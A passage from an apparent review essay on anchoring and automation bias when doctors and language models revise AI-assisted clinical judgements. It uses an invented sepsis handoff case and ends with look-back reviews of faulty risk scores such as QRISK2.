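The best evidence from real patients is a study of the notes nurses write at triage. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Either heart failure or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) can cause breathlessness. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits the entry mentioned heart failure.

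| After adjustment for patients' characteristics | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the label mentioned heart failure, yet clots were about as common in both groups. The 30-day figures are uncertain, but even at the lower end of the confidence interval, the labelled patients' risk would have been only about a fifth lower. The label therefore seems to have reduced testing more than it should have.

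But nurses did not assign the labels at random. Labelled patients had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but the records left out some signs that a doctor would notice, such as swollen legs. Patients may also have told the doctor that their heart failure was back. The figure for clots diagnosed in the emergency department is especially uncertain because, before adjustment, it rests on about two patients among some 4,400 labelled visits.

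Ly and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring. But the doctors ordered fewer tests for clots and more for heart failure, the kind of lopsided testing that Martínez and Martínez associate with confirmation bias. Either way, Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms first, rather than a diagnosis. A "low sepsis risk" banner might influence doctors much as the nurse's label did, but this study cannot confirm that.

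### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can discover from their own patients' outcomes that an AI's labels are wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

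The labels were uninformative. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was ineffective. The recovery rate was 70% with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
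| **Experiment 1:** patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2:** patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 0 | 0 |

Part of the explanation may be that physicians who followed the labels saw too little evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment. The average physician left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

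A shortage of evidence explains the second experiment less well. The average physician treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. About eight of the treated patients and 13 of the untreated patients recovered, roughly 70% of each group, yet physicians rated the drug close to "moderately effective". Those who gave it more often tended to rate it higher. A drug can seem to work when many treated patients recover, if the doctor doesn't compare their recovery rate with that of untreated patients.

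In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians to rate how reliable they thought the AI was. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. Neither a physician's rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveys its doctors about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about who will follow it.

In this artificial setting, the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no examination or history to check the label against, so following it at first was reasonable. They were less justified in still trusting the labels after 60 outcomes. Neither experiment included a group without AI labels, so the results do not show that the AI made things worse than a human's label would have. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not present the labels as an AI's work, produced much the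 same pattern.

The experiments also tested learning across many patients. No physician went back to a patient they had already decided about, or took over another doctor's decision, as Dr B must. The results are more relevant to whether the doctors on Dr B's ward would notice over several months that the sepsis tool was missing cases. If they ordered fewer lactate tests for patients with low scores, they would see little of the evidence that could show that the scores were wrong.

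### When it helps to follow the AI

Clinicians often improve a judgement when they change it to agree with an AI. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear doctors in Seoul to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again, this time with answers from an AI tool that was right in 95% of cases.

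| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 |
| Correct diagnoses lost | 15 | 11 | 20 |

In total, the doctors corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the tool had agreed with the doctor's correct first answer, so its advice does not explain the change. Yi and colleagues think the doctors read the photograph differently the second time. The tool may have caused the other 13 changes.

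Their counts also allow a rough estimate of how well the doctors told good advice from bad. When the tool was right and the first diagnosis was wrong, the doctors switched to the right answer about 85% of the time. When the tool was wrong and the first diagnosis was right, they gave up the right answer about 30% of the time. They were therefore more likely to follow good advice than bad, but their large overall gain came mainly because the tool was rarely wrong. The professors were the most accurate without the tool but fell behind the senior residents with it, partly because they rejected more good advice.

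The study probably overstates the benefit. Every doctor worked alone first, so some of the improvement could come from three months of extra experience. The researchers also used only photographs that two specialists had agreed on, which may have removed the hardest cases.

The losses would matter more with a tool less accurate than the ear tool. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which people read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). If a sepsis model gives more than 20 false alarms for each real case, a doctor who has examined the patient and disagrees with an alert will usually be right.

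Clinicians can also give an AI too little weight. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result, which was randomly assigned to come from either an AI tool or a dipstick, the strip test they use every day. Both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative one should cut them to a third. An initial estimate of 50% should therefore rise to 67% or fall to 25%.

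Doctors changed their estimates by an average of about 18 points after a dipstick result and 11 after an AI result. About a third of those who saw the AI result barely responded to it. The others gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular, and doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In a second part of the study, doctors saw both results together. Those who knew that the AI had already used the dipstick result counted that evidence twice, changing their estimates as much as those who believed the two results were independent.

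Huang et al. and Vinas et al. found opposite problems. A plausible reason is that the Danish doctors had symptoms to work from and a familiar disease, while the physicians in the other experiments had almost nothing except the label. Dr B's situation is closer to that of the Danish doctors, so Dr B might give too little weight to a tool that raised its estimate at 20:45.

### Spotting unsafe advice

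*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a working monitor. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation, and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. The AI's advice was dangerous for two of the six patients.

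Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting physicians who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%, but nobody tested whether the senior doctor would have caught the mistake. In one of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing a nurse then tried to persuade each physician to allow the treatment. Two junior physicians changed their minds and let it go ahead.

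Eye-tracking glasses successfully recorded the gaze of half the physicians. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanation or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have remembered enough to reject the advice without checking. But going back to the data might be the only way to find a subtler error, such as a low score that leaves out a lactate result.

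The unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may have made the stopping rate too high. More plausible errors can be much harder to resist. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

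Experience may protect clinicians more in other tasks. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students were more likely to defer to the AI.

### Judging before seeing the output

One proposed remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. They can then compare the two, although they may also become attached to their initial judgement.

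*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised test with student teachers in China. Some chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high among those who had judged first. When the advice was correct, their odds were 18% lower, with a plausible range of 40% lower to 13% higher. Judging first may therefore reduce accuracy when the advice is correct, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

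Few studies of clinicians test whether judging before getting AI help protects them. The pathologists, ear doctors, Danish family doctors and intensive care physicians all judged first, so researchers could measure how much they changed their minds but not the effect of the order. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, varied the order for clinicians, but their first answers also seem to have influenced the AI. Physicians can still improve an answer after committing to it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% initially made the right choice about where to send a patient and how urgently, and many of the later gains with AI help came on that question.

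One variation shows the AI's answer only when it contradicts the person's own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who saw a contradiction kept 84% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when it was right. Overall, they performed no better than with ordinary advice. However, patients may prefer a doctor who judges first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making an independent assessment.

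Hospital software often makes this order impossible. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes opening a chart and seeing a sepsis banner before reading the patient's history. Dr B has also already heard the score and the diagnosis from Dr A at the handoff. Dr B could still write down a fresh estimate before looking at the tool again. No trial seems to have tested hiding an earlier score or diagnosis from the doctor who takes over.

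### Giving a reason to reconsider

A specific warning might give Dr B something to act on, which a general instruction to "keep an open mind" does not. The closest test of such a warning is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

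Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it cannot show which one helped. Physicians who saw the ratings were also warned from the start that the advice might be wrong. A lactate result at 20:40 is a different kind of warning because it arrives after a doctor has acted on the advice.

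In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with several experimental displays. The displays showed cues such as unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done. Some cues led physicians to resolve a contradiction, and others led them to consider an alternative. The study does not show whether patients would have done better.

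The wording of a message should probably fit the bias it is meant to counter. Martínez and Martínez suggest countering anchoring with a short delay or by asking for several possible diagnoses at the start. For confirmation bias, they recommend looking for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. At 20:40 a message could therefore read: "The first lactate result is raised. The 14:00 score did not include it. What would you expect to find if this were sepsis?" Dr B would then know what had changed and be prompted to look for the evidence most likely to overturn "viral illness". No study seems to have tested such a message, or a trigger that the first doctor wrote in advance, in AI-assisted decisions about real patients.

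### Asking a fresh reviewer

A new doctor has less invested in the first answer, but may still accept it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions on mammograms first read by a person or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a person, because the AI flagged too many women without cancer.

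If doctors question software more readily than they question colleagues, a doctor's sign-off could remove some of that useful doubt. Once Dr A has accepted the tool's low estimate and written "viral illness", Dr B sees a colleague's diagnosis, even if it came largely from the software.

The next-day review of children's X-rays in Leipzig shows that a routine second look can find mistakes. But the reviewers there were specialists checking the work of junior doctors, while Dr B may have no more experience than Dr A. No study seems to have compared how often the original doctor and a newcomer correct the same AI-assisted decision after new evidence arrives, so the value of a fresh reviewer at a handoff is still a reasonable guess.

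If Dr B calls a senior colleague, the order in which Dr B gives the information may matter. Opening with "I have a patient with a virus and a slightly high lactate" encourages the colleague to start by assuming a virus. Dr B could instead give the vital signs, the lactate and the time of the paracetamol, ask what the colleague thinks, and only then mention Dr A's diagnosis and the 4%.

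## How language models revise an earlier assessment

Suppose the 4% estimate at 14:00 had come from a language model. At 20:40 Dr B returns to the same conversation and types, "The lactate is raised. Does that change anything?" The model works out its answer from all the text in the conversation, which is called its context. This includes both the lactate result and the model's own earlier conclusion that sepsis was unlikely, so the second assessment is not independent of the first.

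The earlier conclusion adds almost no information, because it was based on the fever, pulse and cough, which are still in the conversation. A model that gives it weight counts those findings twice. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier conclusion, but Dr B would reintroduce it by pasting in a note containing "viral illness, sepsis risk 4%".

### A second opinion that has seen the first

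Doctors often bring their own conclusions to a model. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany typically said they worked out their own diagnoses first and then asked a model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Diagnosing first may protect the doctor's judgement, but the doctor's conclusions can still sway the model.

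Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI for a second opinion. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper, the AI had instructions to complete an "independent analysis" before considering the doctor's answers.

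The transcripts suggested that it did not do so. The researchers therefore took 29 cases from each group, matched by case, and checked how often the AI's answer included everything the doctors had listed.

| All of the doctor's answers reappeared | AI had seen them | AI had not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Three diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| Next steps | 52% | 24% |

The researchers had not planned this comparison, the sample was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. It may also have listed the doctor's diagnoses because its next task was to critique them. Even so, a doctor could easily have mistaken this repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation. In the second-opinion group, 97% of doctors agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

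The second opinion was still useful. The doctors' average score rose from 75% to 82%. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% was small enough to be due to chance. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A model that has seen the doctor's answer can still add a missing diagnosis, but its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor was right.

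### The same patients, with and without the earlier answer

In ordinary use, a patient's condition and the model's earlier answer change together, so it is hard to tell which one affected the new estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, separated the two effects using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Half of the patients later went on a ventilator, and the other half, who were similar in age, sex and type of unit, did not.

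The researchers took 6,580 snapshots of patient records at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, stopping before any ventilation began. For each snapshot, a language model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within 24 hours. For the 4,580 snapshots after a patient's first, the model made two estimates, one from the current record alone and one from the same record plus its previous assessment, which it was told to keep or revise.

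The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Seeing its previous assessment increased its error in 46% of the later snapshots, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in 24%. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. The results were almost the same when Zeng and Zhang built a second group of 2,000 patients and asked about the need for drugs to raise blood pressure.

Anchoring on an earlier answer may not be the whole explanation. The model's estimates were 9.5 points higher on average when its input included its previous assessment. At least half of the later snapshots came from patients who never went on a ventilator, so a general upward drift, whatever its cause, would have made the estimates for these patients less accurate.

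A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the previous estimate itself affects the new one. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's record fixed, replaced the previous estimate with an invented one of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and left the rest of the previous assessment blank. Moving the invented number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, so the model gave it a weight of about a third. The number had nothing to do with the patient, although that weight might be reasonable for a colleague's considered opinion. The average error was 59 points when the invented number pointed away from what later happened, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

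An influence of this size could change treatment. If a model relied this heavily on an old sepsis score, its new estimate would be about eight percentage points lower after a previous estimate of 4% than after one of 30%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, that difference could determine whether the patient received antibiotics.

### Bad news and good news

Zeng and Zhang then kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation and need for extra oxygen. They tested small, moderate and large changes in both directions.

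| Change in breaths per minute, saturation and oxygen flow | Estimate if worse | Estimate if better |
|---|---|---|
| 4 breaths, 2 points, 1 litre per minute | Up 16 points | Down 12 points |
| 8 breaths, 4 points, 2 litres per minute | Up 31 points | Down 19 points |
| 14 breaths, 7 points, 4 litres per minute | Up 45 points | Down 26 points |

The model usually revised its estimate in the right direction, and revised it more when the patient's condition had changed more. Its estimate hardly changed when the researchers only repeated the old measurements, so it was responding to the evidence. It responded more strongly to deterioration than to improvement.

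Some of this imbalance is arithmetic, since an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 percentage points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The imbalance then reversed slightly for small changes but remained for moderate and large ones.

Some of the "matching" improvements were probably smaller than the deteriorations because the researchers kept their changes within physiological limits. A saturation of 96%, for example, can fall by seven points but rise by only four, and a patient who is not receiving oxygen cannot need less of it. A doctor might also reasonably be more alarmed by a fall to 89% than reassured by a rise to 100%. The imbalance is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But if a model's estimate rises quickly and falls slowly, a recovering patient could stay on treatment for too long.

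### Instructions and evidence checks

Zeng and Zhang tested two instructions meant to discourage Qwen3-8B from relying on its earlier answer. One told the model to assess the current evidence before considering the previous assessment, and the other warned that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the influence of the old estimate by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the model more accurate, and the warning increased the share of harmed snapshots by about four points.

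The test may have understated how well the first instruction works. The researchers had turned off the model's visible reasoning and asked for a single estimate, so it could not write down a fresh estimate before considering the old one. A model that reasons in writing might do better. However, GPT-4 was also told to analyse the case first in Everett and colleagues' trial, and the doctors' diagnoses still seem to have influenced it.

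Zeng and Zhang's other remedy, the evidence-validated longitudinal update, uses the earlier assessment only when the patient's measurements support its effect:

1. The model estimates the risk from the current record alone.
2. It makes a second estimate with the previous assessment included.
3. A simple rule compares seven measurements of breathing and blood gases with those in the previous snapshot. Each clear deterioration counts as +1 and each clear improvement as −1.
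4. If the total is at least 2 in either direction, and the second estimate differs from the first in that same direction, the system uses the second estimate. Otherwise it uses the first.

Suppose the model estimates a risk of 30% from the current record and 45% when the previous assessment is added. If the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen by three points and they need two more litres of oxygen per minute, the total is +2 and the system uses 45%. If only the saturation has fallen, the total is +1 and the system uses 30%. The lower saturation still counts, because it is in the record on which the 30% estimate is based.

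Without the rule, 60% of the changes in accuracy caused by the earlier assessment were for the worse, compared with 47% with the rule. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left the share at about 60%, so the rule did select better revisions. But it kept only 258 of the 4,580 estimates (5.6%). A stricter version that required a total of 3 reduced the harmful share to 42% but kept only 1.7% of the estimates.

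Even the estimates that passed the check were no more accurate on average than those made without the earlier assessment. For this model, a hospital would do just as well by always leaving out the earlier assessment, which is also simpler. The rule might be more useful if the earlier assessment contained valuable information missing from the current record.

All of these results come from models that were poor at the task. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.54 at ranking patients by risk, barely better than chance. Its average squared error would have been lower if it had answered 50% every time. The experiments show what can change a model's estimate, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a clinically useful model would do.

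Zeng and Zhang repeated the basic comparison with seven other open models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families. The eight models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Giving the models the earlier assessment increased the average error in all eight, by 0.4 points to 3.6 points, with the largest increase in Qwen3-8B. The increase was smaller in the larger Qwen and Mistral models but slightly greater in the larger MedGemma model. The experiments with invented estimates, changed measurements, new instructions and the evidence rule used only Qwen3-8B.

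### When new facts fail to correct a diagnosis

A model can also stay wrong when it isn't shown its earlier answer. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger open model, on 181 written cases that it could diagnose correctly when given all the information. In the test, the model started with a short description of each case and could request up to six more facts, one at a time. After each request, it made a new diagnosis from the facts so far, without being shown its previous ones.

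When a new fact arrived after a wrong diagnosis, the next diagnosis was also wrong in 272 of 330 instances. This looks like anchoring, but it cannot be, because the model had no earlier diagnosis to hold on to. A better explanation is that most of the facts were not very informative. Ling had the model rank the facts in each case by usefulness after seeing all of them, without telling it the correct diagnosis. The counts show how much the ranking mattered:

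| Rank of the new fact | Next diagnosis still wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| 2 or 3 | 33 of 53 (62%) |
| 4 to 6 | 58 of 68 (85%) |
| Lower | 166 of 171 (97%) |

In one case, a 50-year-old man had been coughing for two months, and the model attributed the cough to his upper airways. He had Valley fever, a fungal infection found in the deserts of the American Southwest. The model diagnosed it correctly when Ling added that the man had been hiking near Phoenix. When Ling instead added a positive laboratory stain, the model diagnosed a different fungal infection.

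Hiding the old diagnosis therefore removes one source of error, but it cannot supply a missing fact. If nobody had followed up the lactate in the invented case, a fresh assessment at 20:40 would have lacked it, as the one at 14:00 did.

Misleading facts cause a different problem. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 cases from published reports and revealed the findings to a model one by one. After each finding, the model could wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. They tested nine models: Qwen3 in four sizes from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6.

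In 318 of the cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in both a weak and a strong version. When the finding appeared early, final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. The models also still gave the wrong diagnosis a higher probability after receiving all the genuine findings. The partner's cold could have a similar effect in the invented case.

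Rearranging the early findings, without changing their content, also altered the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Because choosing a diagnosis ended the case, the experiment did not test whether a model would withdraw an answer it had already given. It does suggest that a reassessment should present the facts in a consistent order, such as chronological order, and that a hospital should check whether a different order changes the answer.

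### Larger and newer models

Results from small models are a poor guide to the strongest ones, and models can differ greatly. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models' earlier assessments stayed in the context. A model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 instances, and in 212 of these (66%) the diagnosis was still not fully correct by the third round.

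However, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. The numbers are small, but these results suggest that difficulty with revision is not a fixed weakness of all language models.

Braitsch and colleagues describe the persistent errors as anchoring, but they did not run the same cases with the earlier assessments hidden, so other explanations are possible. The third round required a more precise diagnosis than the first, and a model could lose marks by naming the right leukaemia without its exact subtype. The models also requested 26% of the available information in that round, down from 57% in the first two.

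In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which includes newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. The figures fell to 28.8% and 24.3% when a model also had to take all the necessary clinical actions and ask all the essential questions. These scores do not measure how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. A model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to revise, but it could still rely too heavily on a wrong estimate in a patient's notes.

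A model's explanation is not enough to establish what produced its answer. Braitsch and colleagues rated the written reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of their ratings reached a level previously proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning, even though no model scored above 68% overall. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) warn in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that a plausible explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. A stronger test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If a model writes that it has "fully considered the raised lactate", Dr B could leave out the lactate result and ask again in a new conversation.

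A hospital could test its own model using Zeng and Zhang's method. It could insert an invented earlier risk of 10% or 90% into a few hundred old cases and measure how far the new estimate moves. The hospital would not need to know the patients' outcomes, because a made-up number should have little influence on a good estimate. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Reassessing without the earlier conclusion

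The safest general design is to leave the earlier conclusion out of the reassessment and compare the two afterwards. In the invented case, the software could work as follows:

1. Gather the facts with their times, including both sets of vital signs, the cough and sore throat, the paracetamol at 18:00 and the lactate.
2. Leave out the 4% estimate, the words "viral illness" and Dr A's "no" to the earlier alert.
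3. Ask the model for a new risk estimate in a fresh conversation.
4. Show Dr B the old and new estimates together, along with the facts that arrived between them.

The second step is the hardest because a diagnosis can appear in many parts of a record, such as a triage label or the reason given on a test request, which may reveal what a doctor suspected. Deleting all of Dr A's notes would hide the diagnosis but would also remove the examination findings. A practical compromise is to keep what staff saw, measured and gave to the patient, and to remove what they concluded. Treatments have to stay because they affect the measurements, even though an antibiotic order shows that somebody suspected an infection.

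Comparing the new estimate directly with the stored one can also mislead. The hospital may have updated the model since 14:00, and a model can give different answers to the same question. When Ling repeated diagnoses using identical facts, about one in ten switched between right and wrong. The software could allow for this by also running the current model on the 14:00 facts. Suppose the results are:

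| Assessment | Facts included | Risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at 14:00 | Up to 14:00 | 4% |
| Rerun at 20:40 | Up to 14:00 | 7% |
| New at 20:40 | Up to 20:40 | 18% |

The risk has risen by 14 points, but the new facts account for only about 11 of them. The rest come from a change in the model or from random variation. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the answers vary.

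Feng and colleagues tested a related design, in which a model proposed a diagnosis and then checked it against the evidence in a separate context. The check had to quote the patient's record exactly before the system could submit the diagnosis. Combined with a library of facts that distinguish similar diseases, this design raised accuracy in all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 34% to 85%, largely because without the system it had left 60% of cases unanswered. In a smaller test, removing the separate check lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, and removing the library lowered it by 9 to 14.5 points. The checker could see the proposed diagnosis, so the reassessment was not blind.

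If the blind estimate is above the treatment threshold and the old one was below it, Dr B should reopen the decision and examine the patient. The new number should not automatically replace the old one, since either could be wrong. Agreement between the two is better evidence than agreement within one conversation, but both estimates still come from the same model working from the same record. If the patient has become confused since 19:00 and nobody has written it down, neither estimate will reflect it.

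## Correcting past decisions when the tool or the evidence was wrong

When the lactate result arrives at 20:40, Dr B has one patient to reconsider. But if the hospital discovers in June that its sepsis tool has treated every missing lactate as normal since January, thousands of past scores are in doubt, and many of the patients have since gone home, moved to another hospital or died. The hospital then needs a look-back review of every decision that relied on those scores.

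The two best-documented reviews of past clinical decisions made with algorithms involve conventional formulas, not machine learning. In one, British family doctors reviewed patients whose heart-risk scores were wrong because of a software fault. In the other, American hospitals restored waiting time that Black patients had lost on the kidney transplant list.

### The steps of a look-back

Health services already have general procedures for look-backs. In Ireland, HSE's *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), from the national health service, sets out four stages: a preliminary assessment, a risk assessment, an audit and a recall of patients. NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) has more detail on how to run the recall. For the faulty sepsis tool, the work could go like this:

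1. Find who was affected. The hospital's data team lists every patient whom the tool scored without a lactate between January and June, including those who never triggered an alert.
2. Recalculate. The team runs the corrected tool on the same patients.
3. Rank by likely harm. Patients come first if their corrected risk is above the treatment threshold and nobody gave them antibiotics.
4. Trace those who moved, and find out who looks after them now.
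5. Inform the patients and their current doctors.
6. Decide afresh. A clinician judges what each patient needs now.

NHS England wants a senior executive to sponsor the recall, a named person to run it and a database to track every patient. It also warns against including patients unnecessarily, because a recall can be stressful, which gives the hospital a reason not to write to everyone the tool scored.

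Reviewers should judge the original care by the standards of its time, according to NHS England. That guards against hindsight.

For sepsis, the last step would often come too late, because most of January's patients will have recovered or died. The hospital could do little more than explain what happened and treat any lasting damage. A look-back can do more when the decision is still in force. For example, someone who should have been taking a statin for years can still start one, and someone waiting for a kidney can still move up the list.

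### Wrong heart-risk scores in Britain

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In 2016 the company TPP found that the version built into its SystmOne medical records system had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 people, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

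The errors came from the handling of diagnosis codes, not from the formula. Medical records store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 used a different coding system from SystmOne. Some codes were missing from the tool, and others were translated incorrectly. If the translation left out the code for a disease that raises heart risk, the calculator would treat a patient with that disease as free of it and give a score that was too low.

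Pulse's *In full* reproduces the letter NHS England sent to affected practices. According to the letter, the scores were unaffected if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand. The online version of QRISK2 also worked correctly, so a practice that had entered a few dozen patients into both versions might have found the fault years earlier.

The first lists of affected patients were too short. According to Pulse, family doctors received them on 29 April 2016. Each list had around 20 patients and covered only scores since October 2015. By June the estimate had grown to about 100 patients per practice. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP disabled the calculator only in May, on the orders of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), although on-screen messages had been warning of possible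 errors for some months.

Most of the errors were small, and the MHRA (2016) considered the overall risk to patients low. NHS England therefore asked doctors to start with patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold. The threshold for offering a statin had been a ten-year risk of 10% since 2014, when it was lowered from 20%.

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
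|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or any score if the patient has a condition that calls for a statin |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

A patient whose score doubled from 4% to 8% would not be in any of these groups. Patients who might need a statin came before those who might be taking one unnecessarily, which makes sense if failing to prevent a heart attack is worse than prescribing an unneeded statin.

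TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data, not from the data behind the original score. A man might have scored 8% in 2010 and 14% in 2016 because the software got his first score wrong, or because he had aged six years. His doctor should discuss a statin with him in either case, so the latest data suited the purpose. But the number of patients who crossed a threshold does not show how many did so because of the fault.

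#### Patients who had changed practice

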